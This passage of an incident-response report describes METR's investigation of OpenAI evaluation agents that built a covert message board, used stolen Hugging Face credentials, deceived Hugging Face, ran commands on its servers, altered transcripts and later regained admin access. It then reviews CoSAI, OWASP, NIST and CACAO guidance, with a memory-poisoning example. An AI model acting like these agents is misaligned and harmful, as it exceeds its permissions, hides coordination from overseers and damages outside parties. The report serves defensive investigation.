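METR is an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another research group. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

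| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | METR didn't know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million entries | Most of the activity in the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million entries | Slightly under 10% of the board's activity was missing |

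Each transcript records one agent's run, including its reasoning. Most of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of files, so the entries make up only about 70,000 messages and files.

The third visit went better because OpenAI changed how it selected transcripts. It had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. For the third visit, it supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board.

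METR had measured how much the first method missed. It took 100 random messages, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. A search for signs of the attack had therefore missed the agents that wrote roughly three-quarters of the messages about it. Responders should first select the runs that had contact with the shared store, then look for harm in them.

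### Testing completeness with 100 messages

On the third visit, METR repeated the test with the larger set. For each of 100 random messages, an AI agent searched every transcript for the point where an agent had written it. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the likely agent but not the action, and for one it found nothing.

METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts account for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly more confident than the sample alone justifies, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 messages out of 100 runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. For the 93 exact matches, the interval is 86% to 97%. METR separately estimated that resets of the agents' environments had erased 3% to 4% of their activity, which fits the number of messages whose action it couldn't find.

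Because the test samples messages, it can't detect an agent that read the board and acted on it without posting anything. It also misses messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages passing through the service, and METR found this plausible but didn't check it closely. Some agents also exchanged files through outside websites.

A team with a much smaller system can use the same method by picking random entries from shared memory and trying to find the run that wrote each one. If the team can't trace a third of them, its list of exposed runs is probably missing many runs too.

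### Following one coordinator's assignments

The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget took over its notes and began handing out work. METR calls this second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

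Agents that accepted assignments from PHASEONE[big] often delegated parts of them to others, so counting only direct recipients would understate its reach. METR randomly sampled 30 trajectories (records of individual runs) and found that in 9 of them, the agent had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

That is 30%, but the sample is small. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, is

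(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3, *n* = 30 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives 0.323 ± 0.156, or about 17% to 48%. The coordinator's assignments could therefore have reached between 200 and 575 of 1,200 agents. METR would have needed about 255 trajectories to estimate the share to within five percentage points.

The interval also assumes that METR classified all 30 correctly. If its analysis missed one in five real chains and reported no false ones, the best estimate would rise to 37.5%. METR gives no error rate for this count.

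The agents' names made the tracing harder. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project and learned only on the third visit that it referred to an agent. The agents chose their own names and could post under any name, and one admitted to accidentally impersonating another. A run identifier on every message would have prevented both problems.

### From messages to behaviour

An assignment shows only exposure, so to get closer to measuring influence, METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts in sections. From each section, the model picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. METR then matched the messages written with those read, and used a score from 1 to 5 for how much each message had changed what its reader did.

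This gives a rough map of influence across more than a thousand runs, far faster than replay would. But the scores are one model's interpretation of a log. The database also held about 110,000 messages, well over the number on the board. METR thinks many of the extra messages were ones that agents tried and failed to post.

Investigators couldn't replay the incident because OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. METR couldn't query the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. This was a reasonable way to contain the model, but it prevented the most direct way to test what caused the incident. An organisation in this position could let a few investigators run an isolated copy with stand-in tools.

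Without replay, the evidence about causes comes from comparing groups of agents. METR had AI agents tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The tags listed an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, but a direct assignment or division of labour for only 25. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check the tags in detail. If the tags are roughly right, most of these agents joined because they had read about the attack and thought it useful, so a trace that followed only delegations would have missed them.

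OpenAI compared how often solved and unsolved tasks were discussed on the board. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, but it doesn't show which message led a particular agent to join the attack.

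### Mistakes by the AI analysts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

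The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case an agent had deceived Hugging Face, but the analyst's account didn't make that clear. When METR asked another analyst to review the episode, the second analyst suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught no lies in the model's analysis but can't rule them out. It would be safer to give at least a sample of the transcripts to an unrelated model and have a person read the cases where the two models disagree.

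A team can't rely on random samples alone to find rare behaviour. METR used a classifier to search every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human. It flagged 10 cases, of which only 3 to 6 were real, and none of those agents raised the alarm. If there were 6 such runs among 1,300, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 87% of the time. A sample is enough to estimate how far a coordinator's assignments spread, but to find the one run that disclosed a password or sent a payment, a team has to search every run and then have people check the results.

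### Uncertain times and altered transcripts

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website, and assumed steady progress in between. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

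These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test provides little evidence about long stretches without one. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Even small errors matter when agents work this fast. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan, and an investigator couldn't always tell from reconstructed times alone whether another agent had read the plan before the deadline. The reconstructed times are still usually accurate enough to order events hours apart.

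Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR found only small, obvious tests, but says it could have missed subtler changes. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the difference. An investigator would need a log that agents could not alter to resolve the discrepancy.

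OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its decisions during drafting and redaction.

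A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that America's transport accident investigators have. The investigation also lasted only six days and did not cover training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

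### Comparing OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, the same day as METR's. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand. The two accounts can be compared on several events (times are in UTC).

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the main July board | 8 July, about 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40; two credentials | 10 July, 09:41; 14 credentials |
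| Hugging Face's systems first disclose internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent first runs commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The close agreement on the last three times is reassuring, though METR relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details. The seven-hour gap in the first row may reflect different definitions. METR describes the founding agent making test entries for hours before it posted anything meant for other agents, and OpenAI may have counted from the first of those entries. Neither report explains why one counts two credentials and the other 14, a difference that matters more to a responder because someone has to revoke each credential.

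OpenAI's report also covers the weeks before METR's main period. On 27 June, responders investigating an alert found that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the service, so they shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't yet appreciate the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

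OpenAI then installed a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board without the old messages. OpenAI says these agents came from a model trained while the old board existed, and that the training had rewarded improvised collaboration.

The two companies connected their investigations by matching credentials and other rare values that both held, before either had traced the whole attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its systems. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's service.

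The clearest example of agents reusing what others had left behind came after METR's period ended. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the attackers out, agents running a different internal model found material from the earlier activity in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's service. A forward search that stopped when the attack ended on 13 July would have missed these agents.

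Shutting everything down took longer. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July, it had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family and shut that down too.

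## What the CoSAI AI Incident Response Framework covers

METR and OpenAI took three visits to work out how to trace 70,000 messages. A company in the middle of an incident has less time, but it can save some by starting from published guidance such as the AI Incident Response Framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Most of the framework's advice, however, concerns one AI system at a time.

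CoSAI is a project of the standards body OASIS Open. People from Google and Cisco chair CoSAI's governing board. Its workstream for security teams finished version 1.0 of the framework on 27 October 2025. The framework is guidance, not a formal standard, so a company can use the parts it needs.

Version 1.0 of the framework appears to be the latest. The workstream's newest paper, which CoSAI announced in September 2026, is about zero trust, and the list of forthcoming guidance in CoSAI's review of its second year includes nothing on incident response. Readers can check the workstream's public repository, ws2-defenders, for a revision before relying on version 1.0.

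### What a responder can use as it stands

The framework keeps the four phases of NIST's 2012 guidance and adds tasks for AI systems. The table matches the phases to the functions in NIST's 2025 revision, based on CoSAI's comparison.

| Phase | NIST functions | Useful contents |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Inventories of models, data sources and memory modules; quarterly exercises |
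| Detection and analysis | Detect | Triage by scope and impact; a list of evidence to collect |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover | Forensic copies; containment for each architecture; gradual restoration |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement, a category within Identify | A review within one to two weeks of resolution; a named owner for each fix |

The containment advice is more specific than most general guidance because it depends on the system's architecture. CoSAI describes five patterns, two of which add document search (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG).

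| Pattern | Components described | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic language model | 6 | Validate inputs, filter content, make outputs less random |
| Language model with memory | 8 | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation histories |
| RAG | 11 | Quarantine data sources, validate retrieved text |
| Agent | 10 | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that permissions are minimal |
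| Agent with RAG | 15 | Combine the measures above, with attention to interfaces |

CoSAI suggests that forensic investigators ask whether anyone bypassed the guardrails, whether an attacker changed a prompt, whether the system produced harmful content, whether that content included sensitive information, and whether anyone manipulated other data or parts of the system. The supplier company's team could answer all five questions correctly by examining the research agent and its 60 outputs, and still not know about the €4,200 payment.

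Two of the questions also presuppose an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides on a separate guidebook from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, but the OpenAI case had no outside attacker either. A team can replace "Did an attacker change a prompt?" with "Did anything unexpected enter an agent's input?", which covers incidents with or without an attacker.

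CoSAI divides duties between providers, who develop or host models and agents, and consumers, who use them or build applications with them. Providers secure the model and its infrastructure and supply standard guardrails. Consumers control prompts and context, filter content within the application, and detect incidents. The supplier company is a consumer, so it has to trace the false account number itself.

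The company still depends on the provider to replay a run, because a fair test needs the original model version. CoSAI recommends defining incident responsibilities in contracts, and the company could ask for a clause that keeps retired versions available to investigators. If a small customer can't get that clause, it should finish its replays before the version is retired. The partner firm's agent fits neither role, so the two companies need a separate agreement about logs.

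### The framework and the three questions

The framework is most useful for finding out whether a store kept an output. It tells investigators to collect vector database queries and assess whether anyone manipulated the memory. Its architecture chapter lists memory storage, memory retrieval, data stores and indexes as separate components, which investigators can use as a checklist of places to search. CoSAI also wants operators to be able to track which user inputs entered training data. The framework doesn't explain how to find copies that no longer resemble the original, such as the nightly summary in the supplier example.

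The CoSAI framework gives less guidance on identifying which agents received the output. During triage, responders estimate the scope of the compromise and identify affected users and data. Later, they analyse the sequence in which the system retrieved data. A careful team could use these steps to list the exposed runs, but a team that took "scope of the compromise" literally would omit the payment agent because it was not itself compromised.

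CoSAI's forensic tasks also include analyzing tool use, which would reveal the €4,200 payment if the team included the payment agent's tools. The framework doesn't give a method for deciding whether the false entry caused the payment. Its root cause analysis takes place after the incident and sorts causes into design flaws, badly implemented controls, operational failures and new attack techniques. A team could use these categories to explain how the hidden instruction got into the research agent, but not to determine whether run 104 would have paid a different account without entry 412. CoSAI does include attempts to reproduce the attack, but as a test of the repair.

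Even the largest of CoSAI's architecture patterns, with 15 components, describes one agent with its memory, tools and data. None of the components is another agent, a message between agents or a delegated task. In both agent patterns, CoSAI lists cascading effects as a possible result of abusing an agent but gives no way to trace them.

A team could extend the largest pattern to cover this case by treating the planner's messages as one of the payment agent's information sources. CoSAI advises filtering such sources and accepting data only from approved ones. The planner would be on any approved list, so the filter would let its false message through. CoSAI's later paper on agent identity covers delegation between agents, but a responder has to combine the two documents.

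### A playbook that stops at the poisoned entry

The framework's case study of MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user leads an agent to write false records into its own memory, includes a warning that malicious reasoning may spread through shared memory and tools. The matching playbook has no step that deals with such spread. Its sequence is:

1. Monitor new memory entries for suspicious patterns.
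2. If an entry looks suspicious, block access to that part of the memory and isolate the agent's session.
3. Alert the response team.
4. Analyse the entry to confirm the attack.
5. Delete or relabel the entry, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected its planning.
6. Log the incident and finish.

If a detector flagged the research agent's 20 entries, the supplier company's team could complete all six steps correctly without looking up the 13 runs that had read those entries or the five that had read only the nightly summary. The team would have removed the entries, but the summary would remain in memory unless the detector flagged it too.

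The playbook may also end much earlier, because it stops if the detector finds nothing suspicious. A detector that looks for strange reasoning can miss a false account number in an ordinary sentence, and the memory-poisoning classifier in the tests by Ahad and colleagues never flagged the planted document. The playbook therefore needs a second starting point, so that a responder who already knows which agent was compromised can begin with that agent's outputs.

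The framework's playbook for poisoned memory lacks a step that responders need when several agents share the memory, although CoSAI (2025) calls the playbooks "immediately usable by security operations teams" in a post introducing the framework. Responders would need to examine the retrieval log to find out which agents read the poisoned entry, and then notify the owners of those agents. Another of the framework's playbooks, based on the 2019 theft of data on more than 106 million people from the bank Capital One, includes a similar step. After isolating the breached server, responders examine the storage access logs to find out what the attacker took, and then notify regulators and customers.

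### Copying before purging

CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment and to preserve the state of the vector database. For a system with memory, the same table lists resetting the memory and purging conversation histories as containment measures. Those measures appear above the instruction to preserve evidence, so a responder working down the table under pressure could erase that data before copying it.

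The conflict disappears if the team separates containment it can undo from containment it can't:

1. Block agents from reading the suspect entries.
2. Copy the memory, message histories and logs, including identifiers and versions, and record who handles the copy.
3. Trace the outputs and test their influence, working from the copy.
4. Reset or purge the live stores and rebuild the clean memory.
5. Delete the copy when the investigation and any legal duty to keep evidence have ended.

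Blocking comes before copying here because copying a large database may take hours, and agents would keep reading the false number in the meantime. Blocking leaves the entries unchanged, so it destroys no evidence. The exception to this order is an agent's volatile state, which the team should already have copied in the first hour.

### Proposed additions, phase by phase

The additions below are proposals for adapting the framework to groups of agents. None of them comes from CoSAI.

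To support preparation, the architecture chapter needs a sixth pattern, covering systems of several cooperating agents. The pattern's components are the routes by which one agent's output can reach another.

| Component | How it spreads tainted data | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | The receiver repeats a false claim under its own name | Hold messages from exposed agents and keep the text |
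| Shared memory | One entry reaches every agent that retrieves it | Make the store read-only and quarantine tainted entries |
| Delegated tasks | An agent with valid authority acts on false data | Hold the queue and require approval for external actions |
| Shared business systems | An altered record misleads agents that never read the memory | Block the affected records |
| Other organisations' agents | Tainted data returns in what looks like an independent report | Quarantine replies and ask the partner to preserve its logs |

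A company that adopts this pattern should list which agents can write to each route and which can read from it. The quarterly exercises CoSAI recommends are a good time to test the list with a planted fact.

**Detection and analysis.** Triage should include a quick count of the runs known to have received tainted data, and a note of which agents can take irreversible actions or delegate to an agent that can. The supplier company could use its message and retrieval logs to quickly find the 19 runs that received a message or read an original entry, out of the 39 in the full trace. Because the quick count can miss runs, it can raise an incident's priority but should never lower it. None of the 19 runs made the €4,200 payment, but some belonged to the planner, which can delegate payments, and that is reason enough to hold them.

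**Containment, eradication and recovery.** CoSAI lists verification criteria for restoring a service, but a trace needs its own condition for closing. Otherwise the team will stop when it gets tired or when the business wants its agents back. The trace is complete when all of these hold:

- A full search, run after agents lost access to every tainted item, finds no new item or exposed run.
- Each exposed run has a recorded verdict (influenced, not influenced or undecided), and each external action has a response.
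- An outside record, such as the payment provider's list, contains no related action that the search missed.
- Each branch that ended at a missing log or another organisation has an answer, or a written decision to leave it unresolved.

The first three conditions are enough to begin restoring agents. The supplier company meets them by the time it finishes its repair, but the partner firm hasn't answered, so the case stays open. The supplier should set a date for asking again and another for deciding that no answer will come.

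Even a complete search can miss a great deal if the logs are incomplete, so the team should also apply METR's completeness test to its own memory. If the team picks 59 entries at random and can trace every one to the run that wrote it, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of entries are untraceable, because 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. An untraceable entry doesn't invalidate the trace, but the team should find out why the record is missing and whether the same fault affects the compromise window.

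**Post-incident activity.** The team should keep automatically searching new memory entries, database changes and restored backups for the false account number. The search needs to run at least until the last backup from the compromise window is deleted.

The framework's responsibility matrix also needs new rows. CoSAI's example assigns duties for five activities to an incident commander, an engineer, a legal team and a communications team. One activity is taking a model offline, but a model is the wrong unit to shut down for a group of agents. If all five of the supplier company's agents use the same model, taking it offline stops all purchasing. If each uses a different model, the other four keep working with tainted data.

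The proposed rows give each downstream agent an owner, a person who knows what that agent normally does. They use CoSAI's letters, where R marks who does the work, A who answers for the result, C who gives advice and I who receives updates.

| Activity | Incident commander | Trace lead | Agent's owner | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace outputs through all agents | A | R | C | I |
| Pause a downstream agent | A | C | R | I |
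| Decide whether a run was influenced | A | R | C | I |
| Reverse or correct an external action | A | C | R | C |
| Return an agent to service | A | C | R | I |

The owner advises on whether a run was influenced but doesn't decide, because they may be reluctant to find fault with the agent or eager to restart it. One person can own several agents, and a sub-agent has the same owner as the agent that started it. The owner for the partner's agent is the employee responsible for getting an answer from the partner.

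### OWASP's guide and newer official guidance

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), released three months before CoSAI's framework, is a better starting point for a team new to AI. OWASP wrote it for security staff without assuming deep knowledge of generative AI. It includes criteria, arranged by layer of the AI system, for telling an AI incident from an ordinary security incident. Those criteria would have helped the supplier company early on Tuesday afternoon, when nobody knew what was wrong with the research agent. The guide's opening cases, such as Air Canada's chatbot misleading a customer and a data leak through ChatGPT's Operator agent, help little with the three questions because each concerns a single assistant or agent.

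The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published newer guidance on 16 October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Its definition of an agent system can include several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them, so it fits the supplier company better than CoSAI's patterns do.

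Some of the preparation advice would make all three questions easier to answer. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which leaves fewer stores to search. They also recommend limiting agents to intended communication channels and mapping any unauthorised ones, which leaves fewer routes to trace. OpenAI's agents built their message board on a service for installing software, the kind of channel such a map should include. For the response, a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia lists isolating affected systems, revoking credentials, rebuilding compromised environments and establishing the extent of the damage, which roughly corresponds to the third question.

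The practices apply to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition, but the supplier incident doesn't fit well because the agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do tell operators to set up ways for affected outsiders to report incidents and to coordinate with them, but the guidance is still mainly for organisations running the agents. CISA's guidance of December 2026 covers a different subject, which Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, describes as defensive measures against attacks that use AI.

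More specific official advice is still in preparation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update SP 800-61 and a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. Participants recognised at least part of the problem of downstream agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many services, and discussed tracing activity across agents' workflows. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST plans guidance on autonomous agents and will examine how logs should record provenance.

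The planned structure could make incidents that spread between agents harder to handle. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*: attacks on AI systems, and harm from an AI system's use or failure without a security compromise. MeriTalk reports that NIST may cover them in separate parts of the updated guidance. The supplier incident belongs to both categories because an attacker compromised the research agent, while the payment agent that sent the money was working normally. A responder who followed only the part on attacks could secure the research agent and never examine the payment.

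## Writing the investigation as a CACAO playbook

The supplier company's team planned its investigation while the incident was under way. It can save time in the next incident by writing the steps down as a playbook that both people and software can follow. CoSAI describes the CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) format for such playbooks and offers six samples. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a committee specification of November 2023, defines the format. A CACAO playbook is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

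In CACAO, an agent is whoever or whatever carries out a step, such as an engineer, a team or a server, and a target is what the step acts on. When an engineer freezes the research agent, the engineer is the CACAO agent and the research agent is the target. Below, "agent" on its own still means an AI agent.

### What a playbook contains

A playbook can have one or more of eight types: attack, detection, engagement (deceiving an attacker), investigation, mitigation, notification, prevention and remediation. OASIS requires playbooks of each type to include certain activities. Four of the types matter most in the supplier example.

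| Type | Required activity | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | `identify-indicators` | Find the false account number and the entries that contain it |
| Mitigation | `eliminate-risk` | Quarantine the entries and hold payments |
| Notification | `compose-content` | Write to the bank, the suppliers and the partner firm |
| Remediation | `restore-capabilities` | Rebuild the memory and restart the agents |

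The work itself is a set of steps, and there are exactly eight step types.

| Step type | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `start`, `end` | Open and close the playbook, or close one branch of it |
| `action` | Carry out one or more commands |
| `playbook-action` | Run another playbook |
| `parallel` | Run two or more branches at the same time |
| `if-condition` | Choose a branch by testing whether something is true |
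| `switch-condition` | Choose among several branches by the value of a variable |
| `while-condition` | Repeat a branch as long as something is true |

Each step names the one that follows it. The author can use `on_completion` for a single next step, or `on_success` and `on_failure` for different outcomes, but can't combine `on_completion` with the other two. Every branch needs its own `end` step so the software can return to the step that opened the branch.

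An `action` step contains commands, and OASIS defines twelve command types. A `manual` command is an instruction in ordinary words, `bash` runs a command on a computer, and `http-api` sends a request to a web service. Steps share information through variables, whose names begin and end with two underscores. A step lists the variables it uses under `in_args` and those it returns under `out_args`.

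With `playbook-action`, a company can write its repair procedure once and call it from several investigations. The called playbook uses its own CACAO agents and targets. If the calling step doesn't specify a version, the software may run the latest one it has, so someone could change the repair after it is approved but before it runs.

An author can sign a playbook digitally. The signing software puts the JSON into a standard form, computes a hash of it and signs the hash, so any later change to the playbook invalidates the signature. A second party can countersign. If the playbook calls another one, the signature doesn't cover the second playbook's contents, because the first contains only its identifier and version. The team should check the repair playbook's signature separately. Neither signature is evidence that the software followed the steps.

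### Checking CoSAI's six samples

None of CoSAI's six sample playbooks meets the CACAO specification. The one for detecting poisoned training data comes closest. The other five, including the playbooks for poisoned memory, share the same faults.

| In the samples | How many | What OASIS requires |
|---|---|---|
| A `decision` step | 5 | `if-condition` or `switch-condition` |
| A `next_step` field | 5 | `on_completion`, or `on_success` and `on_failure` |
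| The playbook type `incident-response` | 5 | Preferably one or more of the eight listed types |
| Identifiers such as `start-node` or `start--001` | 6 | The object's type, two hyphens and a UUID (a long standard identifier) |
| No `spec_version` | 5 | The value `cacao-2.0` |
| No `commands` in `action` steps | 5 | At least one command |
| No `agent` in `action` steps | 6 | The identifier of whoever carries out the step |

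Using `decision` as a step type is an error because OASIS allows no additions to its list of step types. Using `incident-response` as a playbook type is less serious, since authors may add playbook types when no similar one exists. But a responder who searches a library for investigation playbooks won't find these five. `next_step` may be a mistake for `next_steps`, which lists the branches of a `parallel` step.

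CoSAI's own summary of CACAO would have exposed the main faults, because its lists of playbook types and step types include neither `incident-response` nor `decision`. But the summary is unreliable too. It shortens three step types to `if`, `while` and `switch`, and says a playbook requires only one `end` step, although each branch needs its own.

The training-data sample also has smaller faults. It lists `identify-indicators` among its activities, but none of its steps performs that activity. It gives a command type as `jupyter-nb` instead of `jupyter`, and it supplies a path to the notebook, but OASIS requires the encoded notebook itself.

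A conforming version needs nine top-level fields: `type`, `spec_version`, `id`, `name`, `created_by`, `created`, `modified`, `workflow_start` and `workflow`. The times in `created` and `modified` must include milliseconds. `created_by` must be the identifier of an identity record in STIX, a standard for sharing threat information, but five samples use a team's name instead.

The supplier company would convert the memory-poisoning playbook by replacing its `decision` step with an `if-condition` that tests a variable returned by the detector. The quarantine and repair steps would become a branch with its own `end`. The company should give the result a new identifier and name itself as the creator, because only the original creator may publish new versions under the original identifier. Normally it would cite the original playbook under `derived_from`, but that field accepts only valid identifiers,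 and CoSAI's sample doesn't have one. The company can cite CoSAI under `external_references` instead.

Copying examples from the OASIS specification is risky too. The first complete example has an `action` step with no `agent`, and later examples give a delay as text where the definition requires a number.

### The supplier investigation as a playbook

The company's investigation playbook would have these steps between `start` and `end`.

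| Step | CACAO type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | `action` | An engineer freezes the research agent and copies its volatile state |
| Contain | `playbook-action` | A mitigation playbook revokes access, holds the queues and makes the memory read-only |
| List | `action` | A program lists the research agent's 60 outputs |
| Search | `action` | The team searches the shared memory and adds the nightly summary, making 61 items |
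| Trace | `while-condition` | A trace service follows the items, one hop per pass, until it finds no new exposed runs |
| Respond | `if-condition` | If any exposed run took an external action, a person chooses a response to it |
| Approve | `action` and `if-condition` | The incident commander approves or rejects the repair |
| Repair | `playbook-action` | A remediation playbook repairs the memory and carries out the chosen responses |

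If the trace finds no external actions, the playbook skips the response step but still requires approval, because the memory needs repair anyway. The response step can wait until the loop ends when each pass takes minutes, but it should move inside the loop if passes take hours, so that the team doesn't delay calling the bank about a payment it already knows about.

### The loop

The JSON below defines the loop. Its identifiers are simplified so that readers can tell them apart, but a real playbook should use random ones.

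```json
{
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__trace_id__": {
      "type": "string",
      "value": "supplier-trace-1"
    },
    "__new_runs__": {
      "type": "integer",
      "value": "1"
    }
  },
  "workflow": {
    "while-condition--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000001": {
      "type": "while-condition",
      "name": "Repeat while a pass finds new exposed runs",
      "condition": "__new_runs__:value > 0",
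      "on_true": "action--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000002",
      "on_completion": "if-condition--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000004"
    },
    "action--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000002": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Follow the tainted items one hop further",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /traces/__trace_id__:value/next-hop HTTP/1.1",
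          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "http-api--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000010",
      "in_args": ["__trace_id__"],
      "out_args": ["__new_runs__"],
      "timeout": 600000,
      "on_success": "end--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000003"
    },
    "end--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000003": {
      "type": "end",
      "name": "End of this pass"
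    }
  }
}
```

This is part of a playbook. The rest of the file defines the trace service, which is the CACAO agent here, and step 4, which checks for external actions.

The software tests the condition before every pass, so `__new_runs__` has to start at 1. If it started at 0, the software would skip the trace. In the supplier example, the first pass finds 24 runs, the second 15 and the third none, so the variable becomes 0 and the playbook moves on to step 4.

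The trace service stores the growing lists of tainted items and exposed runs, and returns only the number of runs it has just added. The team has to give the service a fixed end time, because agents that are still running could otherwise keep the loop going. The team also has to configure its playbook software to copy the number from the service's reply into the variable.

The step uses only `on_success`, with no `on_failure`, so if a pass fails, the software goes to the playbook's exception step, which should alert a person. With `on_completion`, the software might treat a failed pass as finished. If the variable then became 0, the loop would end with runs still missing from the list. OASIS lets each implementation decide what counts as success, so the trace service must return an error, not zero, when it can't read a log.

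The timeout is in milliseconds, so this step has ten minutes. OASIS's general timeout variable defaults to one minute, which may be too short for a large log and is certainly too short for a person to read a list of payments.

### Approval before repair

Before requesting approval, the trace service saves a fixed copy of the repair list and gives that copy its own identifier. If the list could still change, the incident commander might approve one repair and the software carry out another.

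```json
{
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__repair_list__": {
      "type": "string",
      "value": "supplier-repair-1"
    },
    "__decision__": {
      "type": "string",
      "value": "pending"
    }
  },
  "workflow": {
    "action--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000005": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Ask the incident commander",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
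          "command": "Review __repair_list__:value. Enter approve or reject."
        }
      ],
      "agent": "individual--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000011",
      "in_args": ["__repair_list__"],
      "out_args": ["__decision__"],
      "timeout": 14400000,
      "on_success": "if-condition--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000006"
    },
    "if-condition--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000006": {
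      "type": "if-condition",
      "condition": "__decision__:value == 'approve'",
      "on_true": "playbook-action--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000007",
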